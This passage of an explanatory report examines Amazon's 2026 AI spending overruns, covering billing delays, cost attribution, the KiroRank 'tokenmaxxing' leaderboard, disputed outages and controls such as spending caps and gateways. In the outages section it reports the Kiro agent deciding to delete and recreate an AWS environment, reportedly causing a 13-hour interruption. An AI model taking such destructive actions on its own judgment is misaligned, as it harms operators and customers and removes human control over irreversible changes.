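All of this assumes even spending, which nobody has reported. A team that began with a few listings and added more each month would have spent slowly at first. If spending doubled every month, the budget would have lasted about two months, and more than half of the $1.8 million would have been spent in the fifth month. One faulty run may also have used up nearly all the money in a week, with nobody looking at the bill until much later. In that case, most of the delay cost Amazon nothing because the run had already ended.

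Even a short delay in noticing overspending is expensive when the daily rate is high enough. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a three-person agency whose AWS bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its access keys and used them to run Claude on Amazon Bedrock, and the agency learned from its credit card that it had been charged $14,000 in a single day. Amazon's failed project spent less than that per day on average.

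### From a call to a cost report

How soon anyone can notice overspending depends partly on how long a charge takes to appear in a report. AWS publishes enough about Bedrock to trace a charge through its systems, though Amazon's own teams may use different systems.

When a program calls Claude through Bedrock, AWS's monitoring service, CloudWatch, counts the input and output tokens. An engineer can set an alarm on these counts and learn of a surge within minutes. But CloudWatch breaks down the counts only by model, as AWS's *Monitor bedrock-runtime inference using CloudWatch metrics* explains, and doesn't show prices. If five teams use the same version of Sonnet in one account, their tokens appear as one number.

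Bedrock can also log every call, recording the time, the caller, the model, the number of tokens and the text. This record is the most likely to expose a loop, because an engineer could see the same request repeated. But the log is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. It also misses calls made through certain endpoints, the addresses where programs send requests.

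AWS then turns the tokens into charges. It updates its billing data at least once a day, so a charge may be a day old when it first appears. According to AWS's *Track usage and costs in Amazon Bedrock*, the finest detail in that data is a daily total for each usage type, such as one model's input tokens. A million useful calls therefore look the same there as a million repeats of one call, if the calls are equally long.

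Customers usually check these totals in Cost Explorer, AWS's cost analysis tool. It shows usage up to the previous day, but AWS's *Exploring your data using Cost Explorer* warns that some figures arrive later. Companies that use another firm's reporting software may wait longer. Broadcom's *AWS cost data 48 hours behind* explains that its CloudHealth product processes AWS's figures overnight, so the latest complete day in its reports is two days old.

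Someone who can act on the figures still has to see them. AWS has two tools that send spending alerts, but neither works in real time. AWS Budgets compares spending with an amount the customer has set. Its data is updated up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and AWS warns that spending can pass the threshold before the alert goes out. AWS Cost Anomaly Detection reports unusual changes from the customer's past spending, but can take up to 24 hours to detect them.

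An alert also doesn't show why spending changed. Finding the cause can take hours, according to AWS (2026), which introduced an AI tool in June to speed up the work.

A customer who has set up suitable alerts should normally hear about a large excess within a day or two. At $12,000 a day, the excess would by then be $12,000 to $24,000. Five months is at least 75 times as long, so if Amazon's internal reports are anywhere near as quick as the ones it sells, slow billing data explains very little of the five-month delay.

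### Working out whose spending it is

Long delays are more likely to come from cost attribution, which means tracing spending to the team, project or job that caused it. A total that covers many teams can be accurate and up to date without showing that one of them is far over budget.

Every call to Bedrock comes from an identity, which is either a user or a role (a set of permissions that a program, or several people, can take on). AWS first let customers break down Bedrock costs by identity on 9 April 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock now supports cost allocation by IAM user and role*, 2026). Amazon took five months to detect the excess spending on author matching, and the engineers described it on 28 July, so it must have begun by about the end of February. If the team was using Bedrock, this breakdown was not yet available when the overspending began. Customers could already separate costs in other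 ways, most simply by giving each project its own AWS account.

To see costs by team or project, a customer also has to tag each user or role with that information, and someone with access to the company's central billing account has to activate the tags. AWS's *IAM principal attribution* says that tags apply only to costs incurred after activation, so a company that activates them in June can't use them to break down its spring spending.

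Shared identities also make it hard to see who is spending. Some companies send all their model calls through a gateway, a single program that passes on requests for many teams. Bedrock records the gateway as the caller, so the bill shows one very heavy user unless the company has set the gateway to pass on each user's identity. The same happens on a smaller scale when several people share a role.

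Even a well-labelled budget may not be visible to the people running the job, because only users with access to the account that created the budget can see it. If a finance department tracks a team's account from a central account, the team may never see the figures, even though it knows what the program is supposed to be doing.

### Credits that hide charges

AWS gives some startups up to $100,000 in Activate credits, which they can spend on Claude through Bedrock. A startup can use Claude heavily and owe nothing until the credits run out.

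Several of AWS's cost tools show what a customer owes, so they show very little while credits cover the bill. Sennett writes in *Viewing Cost Explorer Usage with AWS Credits* that Cost Explorer hides usage paid for with credits unless the customer changes a filter. In *Billing Alarm that Measures Credits Spent / Resource Usage*, a question on AWS's support forum, a customer using credits complains that a CloudWatch billing alarm always reads zero. The accepted answer explains that the alarm always subtracts credits from charges, and recommends AWS Budgets, which can leave credits out.

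AWS's *CostTypes*, a technical reference for Budgets, shows that a cost budget includes credits by default. A customer who creates one without changing that setting may get no alert until the credits run out.

### The $30,141 Bedrock bill

In May 2026, the technology news site The Register reported a case involving both credits and a gap in AWS's monitoring. Before running some experiments with Claude on Bedrock in April, an AWS customer had turned on Cost Anomaly Detection and asked for an alert whenever spending on any AWS service rose by at least $100 and at least 40%.

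Thirty days later, the customer received a bill for $30,141.33 in Bedrock charges and $675.07 for supporting infrastructure, according to Finout's *What the Latest AI Cost Disasters Are Teaching FinOps Teams* (2026). The experiments had also used up $8,026.54 in Activate credits before any charges appeared on the bill, and Cost Anomaly Detection had sent no alerts.

The customer's threshold was easily low enough, but Cost Anomaly Detection did not cover the charges. Although customers use Claude inside Bedrock, AWS billed it through AWS Marketplace, its shop for other companies' products, with "Anthropic, PBC" as the seller. The tool did not monitor Marketplace purchases, and AWS gave Claude on Bedrock as an example of this exclusion in its documentation.

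The documentation mentioned the exclusion, so Finout, which sells a competing monitoring product, is a little generous in concluding that the customer "did everything right". But the mistake was very easy to make, because AWS presents Bedrock as one of its own services and the customer had told the tool to monitor "AWS Services". In the newsletter Last Week in AWS, Corey Quinn, the AWS cost specialist who mocked Amazon's own overruns, called the arrangement a trap for people who thought they were being careful.

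Quinn also wrote that the credits had masked the spending for weeks. If they paid for Claude and the customer spent at an even rate, the credits would have lasted only about six days. The spending therefore probably began slowly and rose sharply later, which is a good reason to be cautious about the even rate assumed for Amazon.

Finout says the customer received no notification when the credits ran out, although AWS's *Apply for Activate Credits* says that AWS emails startups when they have used 75% of their credits and again when they have used them all. The emails may have failed to arrive or gone to an address that nobody checked.

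AWS responded to the problem by recommending AWS Budgets, correctly noting that a cost budget includes Marketplace charges. Even with credits included, a monthly budget of $1,000 would have triggered an alert within about a day of the charges passing that amount. Most of the $30,141.33 could probably have been avoided, unless the spending came in one burst. But AWS was expecting a lot of customers who had already switched on one of its tools for catching unexpected costs. They had to know that this tool ignored Claude and that AWS Budgets did not.

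On 19 August 2026, AWS (2026) announced that Cost Anomaly Detection now covers Claude and other third-party models on Bedrock. Customers don't have to set anything up, but the change excludes AWS's China regions and GovCloud, its separate regions for US government work. Other Marketplace purchases still need a budget (The Exam Room, *Flash Card*). The announcement came three weeks after the Financial Times' story but does not mention Amazon's own overruns.

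No report shows that Amazon's internal projects were billed the same way. The author-matching team may not have used Bedrock, and if it did, Amazon may not have charged its own departments through Marketplace. The Bedrock customer also discovered the overspending after one month, when the bill arrived, while Amazon took five months.

### Monthly reviews and steady overspending

Many managers compare spending with a budget once a month. AWS normally finalises each bill around the 3rd of the following month, according to an answer in *Discrepancy In Amortized Cost Results*, another thread on its support forum. If a fault begins on the 1st, a manager who waits for the final bill will see it about 33 days later. At an even $12,000 a day, the author-matching project would have spent the following amounts by the time someone noticed:

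| Noticed after | Total spent | Share of the $187,500 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $12,000 | 6% |
| 2 days | $24,000 | 13% |
| 14 days | $168,000 | 90% |
| 33 days | $396,000 | 211% |
| 150 days | $1,800,000 | 960% |

At least four monthly bills would have come out during the five months the overspending went unnoticed. A monthly review would have been slow enough to let the project spend twice its budget, but it doesn't explain such a long delay. Either nobody compared the project's spending with its budget, or the people who looked at the bills couldn't identify the project's spending in them.

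A large shared total could have hidden the overspending. The project would have spent about $360,000 a month. If its department already spent $5 million a month on models, the project would have added only about 7%, too little to trigger an alert set for a 40% rise, like the Bedrock customer's. A manager who expected AI use to grow might have thought the increase was normal.

Steady overspending is also hard for a tool like Cost Anomaly Detection to catch, because it looks for changes in spending and doesn't check the total against the project's budget. For a new service, the tool needs 10 days of past spending before it can detect anything, according to AWS. By then this project would have spent $120,000. After that, the tool would compare each $12,000 day with earlier $12,000 days, so spending that was far too high from the start may never look unusual.

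AWS Budgets does better here because it compares spending with a fixed amount. But AWS says the tool sends an alert about actual spending only once in each budget period, when spending first reaches the threshold. With a budget covering the whole project and a single alert at 100%, the team would have received one message, on about day 16 or 17. If the recipient was on holiday or had changed jobs, no reminder would have followed. Budgets can also send a warning when spending is likely to exceed the budget, and can repeat it if the forecast falls and rises again. But it needs about five weeks of data to make a forecast, and in that time this project would have spent $420,000.

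It is unclear whether anyone at Amazon had set up spending alerts for the three projects. The Financial Times reported a lack of spending controls, which could mean that a project had no alert or that nobody acted on one. The remedy depends on which happened. TechSpot reported that Amazon planned better real-time tracking of spending. If the company's cost reports were already only a day or two old, faster figures would have saved perhaps $24,000 of the $1.8 million. It would have mattered much more to give one person the project's budget and daily spending figures and make them responsible for comparing the two.

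## How Amazon encouraged AI use and then changed its advice

In the first half of 2026, many people at Amazon had reasons to see heavy use of a model as a good sign, even though it could push a project over budget. Managers tracked how often their staff used AI tools, and an internal leaderboard ranked employees by how many tokens they used.

### Targets and dashboards

In June 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, sent a company-wide email urging staff to "use and experiment with AI whenever you can". He also predicted that AI would shrink the corporate workforce. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs, nearly a tenth of the total, between October 2025 and January 2026. The company has said that AI did not drive those cuts, but one engineer told the Guardian that people who failed to adapt risked losing their jobs in the next round.

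That engineer was one of more than half a dozen current and former employees who spoke anonymously to Bansal (2026) for *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*. They described a dashboard on which managers could see which AI tools each person used and how often. A second dashboard, which the Guardian viewed, showed teams how widely and deeply they were using AI. One employee's principal engineer told the people who reported to him that he checked it every day.

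The best-known target was for 80% of developers to use AI tools each week, but accounts differ on who set it. Bansal reported in March that some managers had set it for their own teams. According to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, the Financial Times reported in May that Amazon itself had set targets for more than 80% of its developers. Amazon told the Guardian that it does not "mandate" the use of AI tools. This doesn't rule out a target, since a company can aim for 80% without requiring any particular person to take part, though employees whose bosses check the figures daily may see little difference.

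A weekly target of this kind gives developers a reason to use AI, but not to use it heavily. At the price in the earlier worked example, a developer could meet it with a single call costing just over a cent.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Fortune that most people won't change how they work without an incentive, which is a reasonable argument for such a target. But he worried about rewarding the amount of use, because people who are told that using more of something will bring success will use more of it.

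Employees also suspected that AI use affected their careers. One told Bansal that the template for promotion documents now included a question about how the candidate had used AI. Amazon replied that it doesn't instruct managers to consider AI use in evaluations. That leaves managers free to do so on their own, and at least one employee later described a manager who had.

### Employees who found the tools unhelpful

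Several people Bansal interviewed said the tools slowed their work. A New York developer, whom the article calls Dina, was expected to use Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent. She said it often produced faulty code, which she had to repair or throw away. A supply chain engineer said AI tools helped her in only about one attempt in three, and that checking the results could take longer than doing the task without AI. Another engineer heard a teammate say that an agent had saved him a week of work, then looked at the code and found dozens of comments from colleagues about basic problems.

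Earlier accounts were similar. eWeek's *Amazon Workers Warn Rapid AI Push Risks Jobs, Climate, and Democratic Norms* quoted a software engineer who had heard that her team should do twice as much work because of AI, though the tools did not reliably make the team more productive.

Amazon answered that experiences differ, but that the "vast majority" of its teams report getting "a lot of value" from the tools they use every day. Neither side offers much evidence about the typical employee. The half a dozen people who agreed to talk to a newspaper are too few and too self-selected to represent a corporate workforce of about 350,000. Amazon hears from far more people, but it published no figures with its reply, and staff may hesitate to criticise tools favoured by an employer that is cutting jobs. Both accounts could easily be true, since a tool that writes routine code well can still be poor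 at other work.

The complaints are relevant mainly because they concern the choice of task. The supply chain engineer objected to starting with a tool and then looking for a use for it, not to the tools themselves. A team that works this way could end up paying for a model to do something that an ordinary program does almost for free.

### KiroRank

Some employees built KiroRank, a leaderboard that ranked colleagues by their use of Kiro and other AI tools. It included badges and was open to staff throughout the company, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026).

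Some staff raised their positions by giving agents work that nobody needed. Agents suit this purpose because one instruction can set off many calls. Employees could also write scripts that automatically sent prompts unrelated to their jobs. The Financial Times reported that some used MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating agents that can sort email, release code or work with Slack. Using AI to raise one's usage figures, whether or not the work benefits, is called tokenmaxxing.

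People did this for different reasons. One employee started after hearing in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough, and told a reporter that maximising the output was "the most fun I've had at work". Others described pressure to use AI. Amazon had told staff that usage figures would not count in performance reviews, but several believed managers were watching the numbers anyway, and one said the tracking created "perverse incentives", as Tom's Hardware relayed. No one has reported how many employees took part.

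### Why the token count became unreliable

A token count can be a fair sign of useful work as long as nobody is trying to raise it. Engineers who don't care about the number use an agent when they have something for it to do, so those who get more done with AI tend to use more tokens. Once a high count brings a badge or a better review, engineers can raise it by doing more useful work with AI, which takes time and skill, or by leaving an agent running on something pointless, which takes a few minutes to set up. As more people choose the second option, the count becomes a worse measure of who is doing useful work.

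This is an example of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (Roytburg, 2026, *That doesn’t sound very healthy*). Lichtenberg later applied the law to KiroRank (2026, *We may be flying blind*).

Ranking engineers by tokens also favours the more wasteful of two equally productive people, even if neither is trying to cheat. By the formula for the agent loop, an agent that takes 100 steps in one session sends 5.25 million input tokens. If an engineer can divide the same work into ten new sessions of ten steps, the agent sends only 750,000. An engineer who uses a single session gets seven times the score and, at Sonnet's mid-2026 prices, spends $16.20 instead of $2.70.

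### The closure in May 2026

Amazon shut KiroRank down on 29 May, less than three weeks after the Financial Times described the tokenmaxxing. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that KiroRank's creators had "good intentions" but that the leaderboard had pushed up costs, according to HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*. "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," he said, asking staff to use it instead to solve problems for customers and the business.

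An internal announcement gave a different reason. It said the dashboard and badges were meant to raise awareness of what AI could do for developers, and that the project had met its goal now that AI tools were widely used. Employees told 404 Media, a technology news site, that they suspected the real reasons were cheating and waste. Treadwell's remark about costs largely supports their suspicion, though wide adoption would also have made the leaderboard easier to give up.

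Amazon told reporters that KiroRank "was never intended to promote the use of AI for usage's sake" and was not "a formal or approved tool". The first claim is believable, since enthusiasts could have built it to interest colleagues, but a ranking by usage rewards usage whatever its creators intended. The second claim is a little hard to reconcile with an announcement that the project had achieved its goal, unless the same enthusiasts wrote it. Amazon's statement also leaves out the managers' dashboards, which were not an employee's side project.

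Nobody has published what the pointless tasks cost. If 100 employees had each run ten of the 100-step sessions above every working day, they would have spent $16,200 a day at standard prices, or about $1.8 million in five months. The employee and session counts are invented, but at that rate a small group could waste as much as the author-matching project cost without any one person's use looking enormous.

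Amazon continued to measure AI use after the closure. It told Fortune that it tracks tokens to understand costs and efficiency, and discourages anyone from using them to judge developers' productivity. HCAMag reported that Amazon had also adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. This measure should be harder to inflate than a token count, because engineers have to release something. It could still encourage them to release work in smaller pieces, or to use AI for code they could have written faster themselves.

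### The disputed outages

Treadwell had already faced another possible consequence of the push for AI. In March, he led a meeting about failures of Amazon's retail site, some of which the Financial Times linked to AI tools. The newspaper had made a similar claim about AWS a few weeks earlier. Amazon disputed both reports.

#### The AWS interruption of December 2025

According to the Financial Times, engineers let Kiro change an AWS system in mid-December, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". This caused a 13-hour interruption that mainly affected China, according to the newspaper's four sources, as cited in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The newspaper also reported at least one other outage involving AI tools.

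Amazon blamed the interruption on a wrongly set permission and denied the second event. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. It called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

The two accounts of the December interruption conflict less than they seem to. The newspaper's sources described what Kiro did, while Amazon explained what allowed Kiro to do it. An agent can delete a system only if it has permission, so Amazon is right that tighter permissions would have helped. Amazon's claim of "coincidence" is harder to accept if Kiro chose the deletion, because an engineer might have chosen a smaller change. The accounts of the second event contradict each other, and no public information shows which is correct.

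#### The retail failures of March 2026

Amazon's retail site had four serious failures in one week in early March. During the worst, which lasted about six hours, customers could not check out, see prices or view account details. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting on 10 March. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the first version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the previous year, and that this line was removed before the meeting.

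Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved code written by AI. It described the meeting as a routine weekly review. It also said the Financial Times had corrected some of its original claims, but that other outlets had kept repeating them.

The document is better evidence than an anonymous recollection, but the reason for the deletion is unclear. Someone may have wanted to hide an embarrassing cause or remove one that turned out to be wrong. "GenAI-assisted" is also broader than "written by AI", since it includes changes an engineer makes by hand after asking an agent for advice.

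Something like this seems to have happened in the one incident that Amazon acknowledged. Fortune quoted the company as attributing it to "an engineer following inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Elsewhere, Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let a user's error spread too far. Better safeguards might well have contained the mistake, but AI was still part of the cause if the engineer was following an agent's bad advice.

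#### What Amazon tightened

Amazon introduced mandatory peer review after the December interruption, but accounts differ on what changed in March. heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon* reported that experienced staff would have to approve AI-assisted code changes. CNBC obtained a note in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools.

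These measures limit what a mistake can break but would do less to limit what it can cost. A reviewer who checks that a program is safe to release may not ask how many calls it will make when it runs on the full catalogue. A team can also spend a lot on a model during testing, before its program reaches a live system.

### The October 2026 guidance

On 27 October, three months after the overruns became public, Amazon published a memo to its software engineers about a revised description of their role. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) introduced the description on behalf of the company's senior engineers. They advised teams to judge work by its long-term results, but acknowledged that these can be slow to appear and are hard to separate from other trends. Amazon had therefore sometimes relied on substitutes such as token use,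 AI tool adoption and the number of code changes.

The memo calls these measures "deeply flawed" because they are "disconnected from what matters". It warns that treating them as targets could raise costs, and describes tokenmaxxing as "at odds with frugality", one of Amazon's stated principles. It says engineers whose work does not benefit from current AI tools should document why and tell their managers. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the memo as calling that result "a finding, not a failing".

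This is a real change for an engineer who was once told in a review to use more AI. But the memo also urges anyone who doesn't yet use AI in their daily work to start as soon as possible. It says that usage figures "correlate well" with the results Amazon cares about, and that people may use them "with care and judgement" when thinking about their careers and their organisation's performance. In June, Amazon had said it discouraged using token counts to measure developers' productivity. In October it was more permissive, or at least more open about what teams were already doing.

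Token use can be a flawed measure and still correlate with good results. Teams that use AI well may produce more and use more tokens, as the memo suggests. But teams with more work to do would also use more tokens, even if AI didn't make them faster. The correlation doesn't show that a team would produce more by using more tokens, and it could weaken quickly if people started competing for rank again.

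The memo suggests that managers compare employees near the 10th percentile of their team's AI use with those near the 90th, find out why the light users use so little, and check whether the heavy users' output has risen to match their use. This is better than a ranking, where an employee could place high by running pointless agents. The comparison would catch that, provided the manager looks at the work as well as the numbers.

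### The link to the three overruns

No report says that pressure to use AI caused any of the three overruns, but the timing is consistent with it. The overspending on author matching had begun by about the end of February, well after Jassy's email and around the time that the press first described the managers' dashboards. Teams looking for places to use AI would also be likely to replace conventional programming with models, the change that the engineers blamed for unplanned spending. One engineer told Bansal that managers' biggest question about any task was whether AI could do it faster.

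This explanation fits the largest case less well. Matching authors to listings suits a language model, so the team may have chosen Claude on its merits. Pressure from above could explain why the team budgeted for a model, but not why it spent 9.6 times the budget. The other two projects, auditing and delivery planning, both involve a lot of exact calculation, which ordinary programs do cheaply, but nobody has reported what the models did in either one.

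Tokenmaxxing is an even less likely cause. KiroRank scored employees on their own use of AI tools, so calls from a program that processes product listings would probably not have raised anyone's rank. Employees who wanted a higher rank also had much easier ways to get one than setting up a project with a budget.

The incentives could have mattered more after the spending began. A sudden rise in a team's token use looks like a success on a dashboard meant to encourage adoption. A manager who had spent months asking for more AI use might have been slow to ask whether it was too much. That would help explain a five-month delay, which slow billing data cannot, but it is only a guess about people no reporter has identified.

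The engineers who presented the cases blamed deployment mistakes and missing spending controls. They knew the projects far better than any outsider, but they might have been reluctant to criticise their leaders' enthusiasm for AI at a staff meeting. The projects' early planning documents would be better evidence because they might show whether each team first considered an ordinary program and why it chose a model instead, but none of them are public.

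## Controls that limit the bill

A company can lower its bill by paying less for each call, but to limit the total it has to stop the calls at some point. A faulty job costs less with a discount but runs just as long.

### Paying less for each call

Prompt caching is a discount on text that a program sends repeatedly. The provider stores the processed text for a short time, so the model doesn't have to process it again. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes, or twice the normal price for an hour. Reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price on most Claude models and a twentieth on Sonnet 5.5. The five-minute option saves money the first time a program reuses the text, because storing it and reading it back costs 1.25 + 0.1 times the normal price, compared with 2 times for sending it twice without caching.

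The invented job from earlier sends 3,000 input tokens per call and costs $0.0135 per call. If 2,000 of those tokens are instructions that never change, caching cuts the cost to about $0.0081, a saving of 40%. Caching saves more on agents because they resend so much text. The 20-step agent that cost 84 cents would cost about 24 cents. But caching doesn't make output cheaper, and it raises the cost of a program whose requests have nothing in common, because storing text costs extra and the text is never reused.

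Anthropic also halves the price of input and output for batches, which are large groups of requests whose answers the customer can wait for. Author matching looks like a good candidate, since no shopper is waiting for the result. Agents are harder to batch because each step depends on the previous answer, and Anthropic doesn't give the discount on agents it hosts. A team that submits a million requests at once also risks committing to most of the cost before anyone reads a bad answer.

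Switching to a smaller model can save more than either discount. In mid-2026, Haiku cost a third as much as Sonnet. Haiku 5.5 now costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, a twentieth of the price of Sonnet 5.5. Those prices apply to requests of up to 100,000 tokens. Longer requests cost five times as much per token, so input costs one cent for a 100,000-token request and about five cents for a slightly longer one. An agent with a growing history could exceed that limit without anyone changing the program.

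Anthropic recommends Haiku for simple tasks, including classification, and Sonnet for most work in live systems. Matching authors with the same name falls between the two, so the team's choice of Sonnet seems reasonable. Nobody has reported whether the team tried Haiku.

Routing chooses a model for each request. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Intelligent Prompt Routing is now generally available* (2025) describes a service that chooses between two models from the same family, such as a Haiku and a Sonnet. AWS announced a newer service, smart routing, on 1 December 2026. It can cost up to 50% less than sending every request to the strongest model, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Expands Bedrock With Access Controls* (2026). The saving depends on how many requests are easy. If the cheaper model costs a third as much, the router has to send it three-quarters of the work to halve the bill.

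### Discounts on the $1.8 million

The table shows what the author-matching job would have cost with discounts at mid-2026 prices, compared with the implied budget of $187,500. This assumes the job was originally billed entirely at full price.

| Discounts | Cost | Multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,800,000 | 9.6 |
| Batch | $900,000 | 4.8 |
| Batch and a model at a third of the price | $300,000 | 1.6 |
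| Both, plus caching that saves 40% | $180,000 | 0.96 |

Batch pricing and a smaller model would not have kept the job within budget. Caching could in theory have brought it $7,500 under budget, but only if the job repeated as much text as the invented one. Cached text also expires after an hour at most, and customers can't control exactly when the requests in a batch run. At today's Haiku price, the same number of tokens would cost $60,000 even without other discounts.

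All these comparisons keep the budget fixed, which overstates how much discounts reduce the overrun. A team that planned to use batches would have budgeted for half the price, so its budget would have been $93,750 and its bill $900,000, still 9.6 times as much. Discounts would have saved Amazon a lot of money, but when the budget already includes them, they don't change the percentage overrun caused by too many calls or by calls that are too long.

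### Pilots and forecasts

The cheapest way to limit the total is to run a pilot before the full job starts. A pilot runs the program on a sample of records and measures the average cost per record. It also shows whether the matches are correct, which may matter more for a project that eventually failed. A person could check a few hundred matches in a day or two.

Pilots can miss rare, expensive records. Suppose that in the invented job, the model gives an unreadable answer for one record in 10,000, and the program repeats the call 10,000 times before stopping. Each of these records costs about $135. A million records include about 100 of them, which doubles the bill from $13,500 to $27,000. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 90% chance of containing none, and even a sample of 10,000 misses them more than a third of the time. The team can improve its chances of finding them by adding records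 likely to cause trouble, such as the longest listings and those with no author.

A forecast multiplies the average cost per record in the pilot by the number of records. Dividing the result by the number of days the job should take gives the team a daily figure to compare with actual spending. If the $13,500 job should take ten days, it should cost about $1,350 a day, so anyone who sees a $5,000 charge for one day knows that something is wrong. The forecast depends on the record count and the schedule, so the team has to check those separately.

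### Limits on steps and retries

A program can limit how much work it does on each record. With a maximum of three retries, the 100 troublesome records above would add about $4 to the bill instead of $13,500. For agents that never finish, a limit of 20 steps would keep the cost per record to about 84 cents under the earlier assumptions.

Steps vary in size, so an agent can stay within its step limit and still read an enormous file. Anthropic's web fetch tool can limit how many tokens a page adds, and a team could set similar limits for other tools.

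These per-record limits sometimes stop an agent that was about to succeed. They also do little to control the total cost. If an agent normally takes 10 steps per record and may take 20, a million records should cost $270,000 but could cost $840,000 without exceeding the limit. A job that mistakenly processes the whole catalogue every night also stays within the limits for each record.

### Alerts and hard caps

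A spending alert covers the whole job, but someone has to read it and act. *A billing alert is not a spending limit* (Heaton, 2026) gives the example of an email that arrives on a Saturday night and goes unread until Monday. Any delay in the billing data adds to that wait. People who get many false alarms may also stop reading alerts.

A hard cap stops spending even if nobody reads an email. Assuming even spending, a cap at the project's budget would have stopped the calls on day 16. A cap at one and a half times the budget would have stopped them on day 24 and still saved about $1.5 million. Having a cap matters much more than its exact level when a job is on course to spend 9.6 times its budget.

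The period a cap covers also matters. A daily cap of $1,250, which is the budget spread evenly over five months, would have stopped the project after two and a half hours on the first day. The calls would have started again the next day, so a fault could have kept wasting $1,250 a day, but the stoppage each morning would have been hard to overlook.

Heaton, who runs a small technology consultancy, says a spending cap forces a choice between letting the service stop and letting the bill grow, and he considers both failures. He suggests sorting systems into those that should stop at the cap and those that must stay up. An online shop must stay up on its busiest day. Author matching almost certainly should have stopped at its cap, since Amazon's shop was already running without it. A stop wastes less if the program saves its results as it goes and can resume from the record where it stopped.

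Claude Code AWS Gateway, an open-source program, can be set to notify people or slow requests down instead of blocking them, according to its *Budgets* documentation. It checks both the user's budget and the team's on every request and applies the stricter result. But if nobody has set a user limit at any level, the default is no limit.

### Stopping when results become too expensive

A spending cap stops a faulty job only after the job has used its whole budget. A team can stop such a job sooner by tracking its cost per successful result, which is recent spending divided by the number of usable answers that spending produced.

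In the invented job, if 90% of the calls produce a usable match, each match costs 1.5 cents. The program could check the cost per match every 10,000 records and stop if it rises above 3 cents. If the schedule mistakenly repeated the whole job every night, each repeat would produce almost no new matches, so the program would stop after 10,000 records and waste $135 a night instead of $13,500.

Successes are hard to count because a program can easily tell whether an answer is readable and whether the match is new, but not whether the match is correct. If it counts every readable answer as a success, a model that confidently picks the wrong author looks cheap. The team could mix in listings whose authors it already knows and use those to estimate how many matches are right. Even then, a run of difficult records could trigger the stop when nothing is broken.

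*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on 304 tasks in which they pay for the tools they use. An agent succeeds only if it gives a correct response, stays within budget and, on tasks that check for it, consults the necessary evidence.

Some teams may prefer to let a person decide whether to stop the spending. AWS re:Post's *Real-Time Spend Governance for Amazon Bedrock with an Autonomous Spend Agent* describes an agent that monitors other agents' spending. In its example, the agent finds a user whose requests each trigger 22 tool calls instead of the normal three. It recommends a hard stop, which an operator has to approve. Requiring approval avoids interrupting good work on weak evidence, but the spending continues until the operator responds.

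### How a gateway enforces a cap

A gateway can enforce a cap on many programs at once because all their calls pass through it. Microsoft's *Cost controls overview (preview)* (2026) explains how this works in Foundry, Microsoft's counterpart to Bedrock. When a request arrives, Foundry checks the budgets that apply to it. If any of them has reached its blocking threshold, Foundry returns an error. Otherwise, it lets the request through and adds the cost to a running total.

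Microsoft warns that spending can end slightly above the limit because the request that crosses it can still finish. Many simultaneous calls make the overrun larger. If a job with five cents left sends 40 calls at once, each is checked while money remains, so all 40 go through and cost 54 cents in total.

A stricter gateway can prevent this by reserving money before each call:

1. It counts the input tokens and looks up the maximum length of the answer.
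2. It calculates the highest possible cost of the call.
3. It adds that amount to everything already spent or reserved. If the sum is above the cap, it refuses the call.
4. Otherwise, it reserves the money and sends the request to the model.
5. When the answer arrives, it replaces the reservation with the actual cost.

If each call has 3,000 input tokens and a limit of 1,000 output tokens, it can cost at most 2.4 cents at Sonnet's mid-2026 prices. With five cents left, the gateway admits two of the 40 calls and refuses the rest. The two calls cost 2.7 cents together, so the job ends 2.3 cents under its cap, with too little left to reserve for another call. For this to work, the gateway has to check the total and make the reservation in one operation. Otherwise, it could reserve the same money for two calls.

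For most jobs, the overshoot is too small to justify much extra work. It can be larger with long requests. A thousand simultaneous calls of 900,000 tokens each, at $3 per million tokens, could overshoot by $2,700. That is still less than the $6,000 the author-matching project would have spent, at its average rate, during a 12-hour wait for billing data.

A gateway estimates cost from its own list of prices. Microsoft's running total uses a snapshot of the customer's negotiated prices and tends to be slightly higher than the bill, so the gateway blocks requests a little early. A bigger weakness is that a gateway can't limit calls that bypass it. A program with its own access key could spend past the cap, and so could an agent that rents servers, as in the DN42 case.

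### Telling agents how much they have left

A gateway can stop an agent but can't make it spend sensibly before it is stopped. Several research teams have tested whether agents do better when they know their budget.

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) introduced Budget Tracker, which shows an agent how much of its budget remains. In one experiment, each agent tried 114 retail customer-service tasks four times each. The tasks came from τ²-bench, a test in which agents talk to simulated customers and use software tools to solve their problems. With a budget of 10, agents using Budget Tracker solved 27.2% of the tasks on all four attempts, more than agents without it solved with a budget of 50. The agents using Budget Tracker also made fewer tool calls and cost less.

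Raising the Budget Tracker agents' budget to 30 increased that success rate only to 28.9%. With that budget, they averaged 6.66 tool calls and three cents per task. Since they typically stopped far short of the limit, the benefit probably came from better planning rather than from being cut off. Their average success rate over single attempts was 61.4%, so they could not reliably solve most of the tasks they could solve once.

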